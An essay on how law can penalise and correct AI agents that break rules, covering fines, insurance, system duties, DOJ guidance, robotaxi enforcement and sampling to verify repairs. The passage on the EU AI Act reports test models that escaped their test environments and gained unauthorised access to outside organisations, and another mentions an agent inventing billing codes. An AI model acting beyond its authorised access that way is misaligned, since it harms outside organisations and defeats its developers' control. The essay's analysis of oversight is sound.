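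With a turnover-based fine, the regulator doesn't have to argue over whether there were 80 violations or 17,600, and the fine can be large enough to matter to a big company. But turnover measures the size of the business, not the harm it caused. A supermarket chain with one small, rule-breaking shopping agent faces a far higher maximum fine than a specialist firm whose agents do nothing but mislead people. Easterbrook's objection to basing the penalty for Dish's calls on its profits applies here too.

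Turnover makes more sense as a limit on penalties than as a starting point. A regulator could estimate the harm from a sample, adjust for the chance of detection, and use turnover only to check that the penalty wouldn't destroy a firm that deserves to survive. Daily penalties could then apply to any defect the firm knows about and hasn't fixed. Penalties set per violation can be arbitrary. In its lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), which is four times California's rate, and nothing about the harm explains the difference.

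### Firms that cannot pay

Raising a penalty above what a firm can pay doesn't deter it any further. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. Better testing would cost $300,000 and halve the risk, which would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 million. But the start-up can lose only its $1 million, so halving the risk is worth just $50,000 to its owners. They would rationally skip the tests, even if the penalty were larger.

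AI agents make the problem worse because a small firm can now do harm on a scale that once required a large workforce. Five people with a rented model could take 5 million actions a day. Some owners may also put risky agents in a separate company with few assets.

One response is to pursue somebody with more money, such as the developer or the parent company. Another is to require the firm to hold enough capital, as banks must, before it deploys agents, though this would keep out many honest small businesses. Where the possible harm far exceeds any realistic penalty, regulators have to rely on inspections and the power to stop the agent. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, have asked OpenAI to halt the tests that led to the July attack until it shows it can run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026).

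When a firm fails, a large penalty could reduce the money left to repay its customers. In a liquidation, US bankruptcy law puts most government penalties behind ordinary debts, so customers who are owed refunds come first. A regulator should follow the same order outside bankruptcy and collect its penalty only after the firm has repaid the people it charged.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can solve part of the problem by providing money that a small firm doesn't have. It also turns an uncertain future loss into a premium the firm pays now. If the premium falls when an agent passes better tests, the firm's owners have a reason to pay for those tests. An underwriter might ask for logs, error rates and a way to switch the agent off before covering the firm.

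But insurance weakens deterrence if the underwriter can't tell careful firms from careless ones, since both then pay the same premium. For this reason, many legal systems limit insurance for penalties. California forbids insurers from covering penalties in unfair competition cases that the state brings, so OpenAI's insurer couldn't pay any such penalties in the current lawsuit. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority bars the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines. Neither rule stops firms from insuring against compensation they owe customers.

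Shared faults also make AI agents hard to insure. Motor insurers can count on drivers crashing at different times, but if 10,000 deployers use one model, a bad update could cause all of them to claim in the same week. Underwriters can limit how many customers they accept on any one model, or exclude AI losses altogether. If the law required small deployers to buy insurance, those who couldn't get it would in effect be barred from using agents.

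## Can the law judge and repair the system instead of each act?

Penalties give a firm a reason to repair its agents, but the firm still decides whether and how. A legislature can instead impose a system duty, which requires the firm to test, monitor and correct its agents properly. The firm then commits an offence by running an inadequate system, and a regulator has to prove that only once.

In the running example, the regulator could base its case on evidence that the insurer never tested how its agent handled cancellations after midnight, or that managers read forty complaints about such charges and left the agent running. It wouldn't need to prove each of the 182,500 wrongful charges. Unlike a negligence claim, the case wouldn't require a victim or a loss, so the regulator could bring it before the agent had charged anybody. But an insurer that took every sensible precaution could still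 commit some violations without breaching the duty.

US banks have worked under a duty like this for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to maintain a programme for detecting money laundering, and having an inadequate programme is itself an offence. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to this offence, among others, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several agencies. It had left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. Prosecutors could prove this failure without working out how many of the unmonitored transactions were criminal.

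### The argument from content moderation

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, made an influential case for judging systems in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Lawmakers tended to picture content moderation as a series of small trials, in which a platform decides whether to remove a post and the user can appeal. Douek objects that the most important decisions come earlier. For example, the platform sets the confidence level at which a filter removes a post and decides how many reviewers to hire for each language. A stricter filter removes more terrorist videos and more news reports about terrorism. An appeal can restore one of those reports without changing the filter.

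Douek wants platforms to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying. She also wants them to publish moderation plans, report on how well the plans worked, and keep data that outsiders can audit. These rules are mostly procedural, partly because the First Amendment prevents the US government from telling platforms which lawful posts to remove. A regulator could demand more of the insurer, because charging for a cancelled policy is not protected speech.

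British and European legislators have adopted much of this approach. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and run proportionate systems to reduce it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but it doesn't rule on individual posts. Because "proportionate" is a vague legal standard, Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a platform that follows them is treated as complying.

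The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU and also requires them to pay for independent audits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts X had verified. The Commission could judge the tick's design once, without reviewing each account that had bought one.

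### What US prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche told US prosecutors how to assess a company's precautions when AI plays a part in a suspected crime. The nine-page memorandum creates no new legal obligations, and the Justice Department doesn't want to become a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. But prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, so the guidance gives companies a strong reason to act as if it imposed a system duty.

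The elements of each crime stay the same. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make the company guilty, and that handing a task to AI doesn't protect anyone who knowingly took part in a crime or deliberately ignored it. Robinson adds that deficient controls don't by themselves prove a guilty mind, except under a few statutes such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Poor supervision would count against leniency for the hospital whose agent invented billing codes, but carelessness alone wouldn't make its managers guilty of fraud.

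Prosecutors can give a company credit for a programme that focused on the most serious risks, even if it failed to prevent the crime. According to the memorandum, which Smalley quotes, detection that leads to "timely remediation and self-reporting" can be strong evidence of an effective programme. Blanche also wants prosecutors to consider whether the company's leaders understood the risks. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, says companies should limit what agents have authority to do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

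An instruction to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a programme works, even when combined with technical limits on what the agent can access. The hospital's agent had that instruction, along with another to maximise receipts. The instruction shows what the managers wanted, but they would have had to check the agent's bills to learn whether it obeyed. Prosecutors would give little credit to a company that told its sales staff to obey the law, paid them by the sale and never looked at what they sold. An agent may also lack the facts it needs to comply. An insurer's agent that never receives the cancellation emails will break the law even if it is told not to.

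Prosecutors will also ask whether the company can give a reliable account of what people told the AI, what warnings they received and what the AI then did. If the company chose zero data retention, meaning the model's supplier doesn't store prompts and outputs, Robinson says prosecutors should ask whether this was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A law firm might have good reasons to choose it for confidential documents, but a hospital that chose it for a billing agent and kept no log of its own would find that much harder to justify.

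### The first cases under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission is preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that would test a system duty on AI developers. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The OpenAI case concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, over which California is also suing. After that attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet.

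The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, to keep the models secure and to report serious incidents. The Commission would have to prove that a company fell short of one of these duties and, to impose a fine, that it did so intentionally or negligently. It wouldn't have to count the agents' actions or show that anyone at the companies intended them. The Commission could argue that a developer should confirm that a model can't reach real targets before testing its ability to hack, even though only three of 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, went wrong.

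A missing report would be easier to prove than poor precautions. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI never filed a required report on a May incident involving RubyGems.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Faisal, Commission officials reply that the exclusion no longer applies once an activity affects people outside the laboratory. The Commission also told Soares that a developer's safety duties last from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less sure, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

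The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped test model can do as much damage as one on sale, but it fits the Act's wording less well. Although the exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The Commission's argument should be easier to make for any model that was already on sale when it escaped, and Faisal describes only one of the three Anthropic models as unreleased. Timing could also cause a dispute, because the Commission gained its power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, after the incidents.

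Even if the Commission wins, its remedies might not fix the underlying problem. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down that model and now uses a different one. The next model could then escape from the same badly secured test environment. Pandit suggests that regulators could require restrictions on internet access during testing, whichever model is being tested, until the developer has solved the safety problem.

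### Tickets without a driver

Driverless cars show how a regulator can move from punishing acts to correcting a system. Police normally ticket the driver for a moving violation, but when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket.

Parking tickets avoid this problem because they go to the vehicle's owner. In San Francisco, Waymo received 589 of them in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 come to nearly $1 million, or about $120 per ticket. Waymo was also giving many more rides, so its cars may not have parked illegally more often per ride. But the tickets evidently didn't persuade the company to stop parking illegally, and paying them may cost less than having its cars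 circle the block.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers. Under the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour was dangerous. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed and braking.

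The notice carries no fine, which Wheelfront calls less than the full fix critics wanted. It is more useful as a lead than as a punishment, because the DMV investigates and decides what the manufacturer has to correct. If the manufacturer can't correct it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). Losing the right to operate in San Francisco would matter far more to Waymo than a $200 fine.

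California's earlier rules let the DMV only suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews in August 2023 and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to shut Cruise down, so it got the company to agree to halve its fleet. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. After claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, the DMV took away Cruise's permit to run without a driver, and the company never got it back.

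The rules adopted in April 2026 add intermediate steps. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also cut hours of operation or require a human in the car. A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

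### A recall that didn't hold

The federal government uses recalls to correct every affected vehicle at once. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, and fix it for free. For driverless cars, the fix is often a software update. After a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider in 2021, investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that made the driving software shut down. The company corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted that the three affected cars could stay on the road. Deciding in court whether the car had been careless could have taken longer.

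Waymo had less success with construction zones. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incidents in which its cars drove into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It resumed the rides later in the year, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Within days, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

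On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and no cars had collided. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

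The ban shows the advantages of a system remedy. The DMV didn't need to convict Waymo of a dozen traffic offences, and the order applied to every car at once. It didn't cover city streets, where the DMV hadn't found the same danger. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure isn't specific to freeways, but if it holds there, sending passengers back to human drivers could injure more people than the construction zones would have. A regulator should keep such a ban as narrow and short as safety allows.

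### Choosing a remedy

For the insurer, the mildest remedy would be an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A defendant who disobeys can be fined for contempt. US federal courts must describe what they forbid in reasonable detail, and appeals courts often strike out orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law. An order not to charge a card after the customer's cancellation arrives would be specific enough, but if it allowed no errors, the insurer might be in contempt by the next morning. The court could instead order the insurer to fix the midnight defect by a certain date, refund any later errors within a week and keep the error rate below a stated level. That would look like permission to break the law occasionally, but it would be more honest than an order nobody could obey.

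A regulator could also order an update. One corrected version can replace every copy overnight, but it can spread a new fault just as quickly. The regulator will rarely know the software well enough to specify the change, so it would do better to set the result it wants and let the insurer's engineers find a way to achieve it.

Suspension protects customers while the engineers repair the agent. The regulator could copy California's targeted restrictions and stop the agent from handling cancellations between midnight and morning, leaving those to a clerk. It would need to suspend the whole agent only if nobody knew what was causing the charges.

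An outside monitor suits a firm that the regulator doesn't trust to repair itself. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, it had to accept an independent monitor for three years. TD Bank also accepted a monitor, along with a limit on the size of its US business. The firm usually pays the monitor, which saves public money but may make the monitor reluctant to offend the firm or to finish the job. A monitor for AI agents would need engineers to rerun the agent and read its logs, as well as lawyers to interview managers.

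Deleting a model is the most drastic remedy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the FTC made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete the images from its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them, and banned the company from using such systems for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches with suspected shoplifters. The FTC accused the company of failing to test the system's accuracy or track its mistakes, so the case didn't require a trial for each falsely accused shopper.

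Deleting a model makes sense when a firm built it from data it had no right to use, because the firm would otherwise keep the benefit. Deletion would do little for the insurer's customers if the fault lay in the agent's instructions, because the insurer could give the same instructions to a new model. If thousands of other businesses relied on the deleted model, they would all lose it because of the insurer's mistake.

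### Has the repair worked?

Waymo's recall shows why a regulator shouldn't assume a repair has worked. The regulator should check by sampling the system's actions again afterwards, concentrating on the situations where the fault occurred.

Suppose the insurer's agent used to make a wrongful charge after 70% of midnight cancellations, and the firm says an update has fixed the problem. The regulator draws 300 midnight cancellations at random from the weeks after the update and reads the files, which takes a few days. If it finds no wrongful charges, it can conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that the error rate is below 1%.

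Requiring zero errors would be hard on a firm whose repair is good but imperfect. An agent that still errs once in 1,000 cancellations would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The regulator could instead sample 1,000 cancellations and allow up to four errors. The same agent would then pass more than 99% of the time, and a pass would still show that the error rate is below 1%.

Showing that the agents have improved overall takes much more work. If the firm halved its violations from 500 a day to 250, a sample of 100,000 actions would contain about ten violations before the repair and about five after it. With 15 violations in total, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the regulator would need about 360,000 actions from each period. Skimming all 720,000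 at ten seconds each would take 2,000 hours, so it would make sense to sample mainly from the actions that a monitor flags.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo's freeway ban, which will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. California requires 50,000 miles at each stage of testing before it allows ordinary driverless cars into commercial service. Driving that far without entering a closed work zone would show only that the cars enter one less than about once every 17,000 miles. Driving past 300 work zones without entering one would be more informative, but it would still allow an error at one zone in 100, which could mean ten incursions a week if the fleet passed 1,000 zones a week. Simulations can supply thousands more tests, provided that the simulated zones resemble the ones that confused the cars.

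A test result applies only to the version tested. The regulator should sample again after each major update without announcing which cases it will use, because engineers who know the cases may unintentionally fix those and little else. If a test wrongly fails a good agent 5% of the time, that agent has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 tests. After a failure, the regulator should therefore test a larger sample before deciding whether to suspend the agent.

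### Agents designed to obey the law

It would be better still if agents didn't break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. They also suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. A court could then decide whether an agent had broken the law and, if it had, hold its developer or deployer responsible.

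Training agents to obey the law is attractive because an agent can refuse before anyone is harmed, whereas a penalty comes months later. It should work well against orders that are plainly criminal. It helps less with the insurer's defect, since an agent that misreads a cancellation will treat the charge as lawful. The Justice Department's scepticism about instructions to follow the law also applies here. Training is stronger than instruction, but somebody still has to measure whether the agent obeys.

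Another safeguard is to check each action before the agent takes it, as the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would. A check that blocks actions needs to be more accurate than a monitor that only flags them, because a false alarm can hold up a lawful payment. The table uses the earlier monitor, which catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful actions. It assumes that irreversible actions, 0.8% of the total, break the law at the same rate as other actions.

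| What the software checks in advance | Actions checked a day | Violations blocked | Lawful actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 5,000,000 | 475 | 5,000 |
| Irreversible actions only | 40,000 | About 4 | 40 |

Blocking 5,000 lawful actions a day to stop 475 unlawful ones would annoy a lot of customers. Checking only the irreversible actions would stop far fewer violations, but those violations would include the ones that a refund or an apology can't undo. This check would block 44 actions, which one employee could review in half a day. The firm could let the other actions go through and correct the mistakes afterwards.

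Cheaper checks could also change which rules are worth having. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will reduce the cost of complying with regulation. They suggest writing laws that take effect only once software can do the compliance work below a set cost. For example, a legislature could pass a law now that requires a check on every payment, but have it take effect only when a small shop could afford the software. However, someone would have to certify that the software met this condition, and firms that disliked the rule would have an incentive to insist that it didn't, leaving customers unprotected during the dispute.

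All these designs require software to determine what the law is. Even when the law was a numerical speed limit, 52 programmers disagreed about how many tickets to issue. Many rules for business use words such as "misleading", "reasonable" or "without undue delay", which legislators left vague so that courts could apply them to cases nobody had foreseen. An agent that refuses to act whenever the law is unclear would be useless to a business, but one that always goes ahead would resolve every unclear case in its owner's favor.

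Mistakes about the law also spread further than they used to. Suppose a cancellation takes effect when the insurer "receives" it, and a customer's email arrives two minutes before a payment is due but the agent opens it five minutes later. A hundred clerks would probably handle such cases differently, somebody would complain, and eventually a court would settle the question. If a thousand insurers use one developer's model, the developer's engineers settle the question for all of them when they release it, perhaps unknowingly.

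That gives private companies a power of interpretation that normally belongs to judges, and the developer's customers are the insurers, not the people they insure. The law could partly address this by requiring developers to publish how their agents interpret rules that affect many people, and by letting regulators or consumer groups ask a court for a ruling before the agents have applied an interpretation a million times. Agents could also pass doubtful cases to a person and log each referral. A court ruling could then reach every copy of an agent within days, much faster than it would reach a hundred clerks.

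### Paperwork, and the people harmed

The most serious criticism of system duties is that they reward firms for producing documents. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how US employers responded to discrimination law by adopting policies, training courses and complaint procedures. Judges gradually began to treat these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. A deployer could do the same with risk assessments, and could have an AI agent write hundreds of them.

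Regulators can contribute to this, because it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that a system is bad. In October 2025, Ofcom issued one of its first fines under the Online Safety Act, £20,000 against the message board 4chan, for failing to answer information requests, including one for its risk assessment. Regulators need such documents to do their job, but a site could submit a well-written assessment and be just as dangerous.

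Testing results is the best protection against compliance that exists only on paper. US prosecutors already have to ask whether a compliance programme is well designed and whether it works in practice. The brokerage that closed millions of alerts without meaningful review had a surveillance system and staff to run it, but reopening 50 of those alerts at random would have revealed the problem. An insurer should fail if a sample shows that its agent still charges people who have cancelled, even if its documents are perfect. If the sample shows almost no errors, untidy documents might deserve only a warning.

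System duties can also leave victims without a finding that they were wronged. A ruling that the insurer tested its agent badly doesn't establish that the agent wrongly charged any particular customer. The insurer might pay a fine and improve its testing without ever telling the people who lost money.

However, individual claims can exist alongside a system case. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge the removal of a post while the Commission examines the platform's systems. In the US, a regulator's victory can make individual claims much easier. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had already proved that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court held that shareholders suing separately could stop the company from disputing this again. If a regulator proved the midnight defect in court, a customer might then need to show only that she had cancelled after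 midnight and paid.

Customers can rely on a regulator's case to prove a defect in the system only if the case ends in a judgment. Most firms settle, usually without admitting anything, which leaves each customer to prove the defect from the beginning. A regulator settling with an insurer, for example, could require it to admit the defect, keep the logs and notify every affected customer. Legislatures could also pause the time limit on individual claims while the regulator's case continues, as US antitrust law does, so that customers don't lose the right to sue while they wait.

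Some people will want a decision on their own case even after the refunds arrive. If an insurer's AI agent wrongly reports a customer for fraud, proof that 3% of its reports were false won't clear her name. She needs somebody to look at her case and find that she did nothing wrong.
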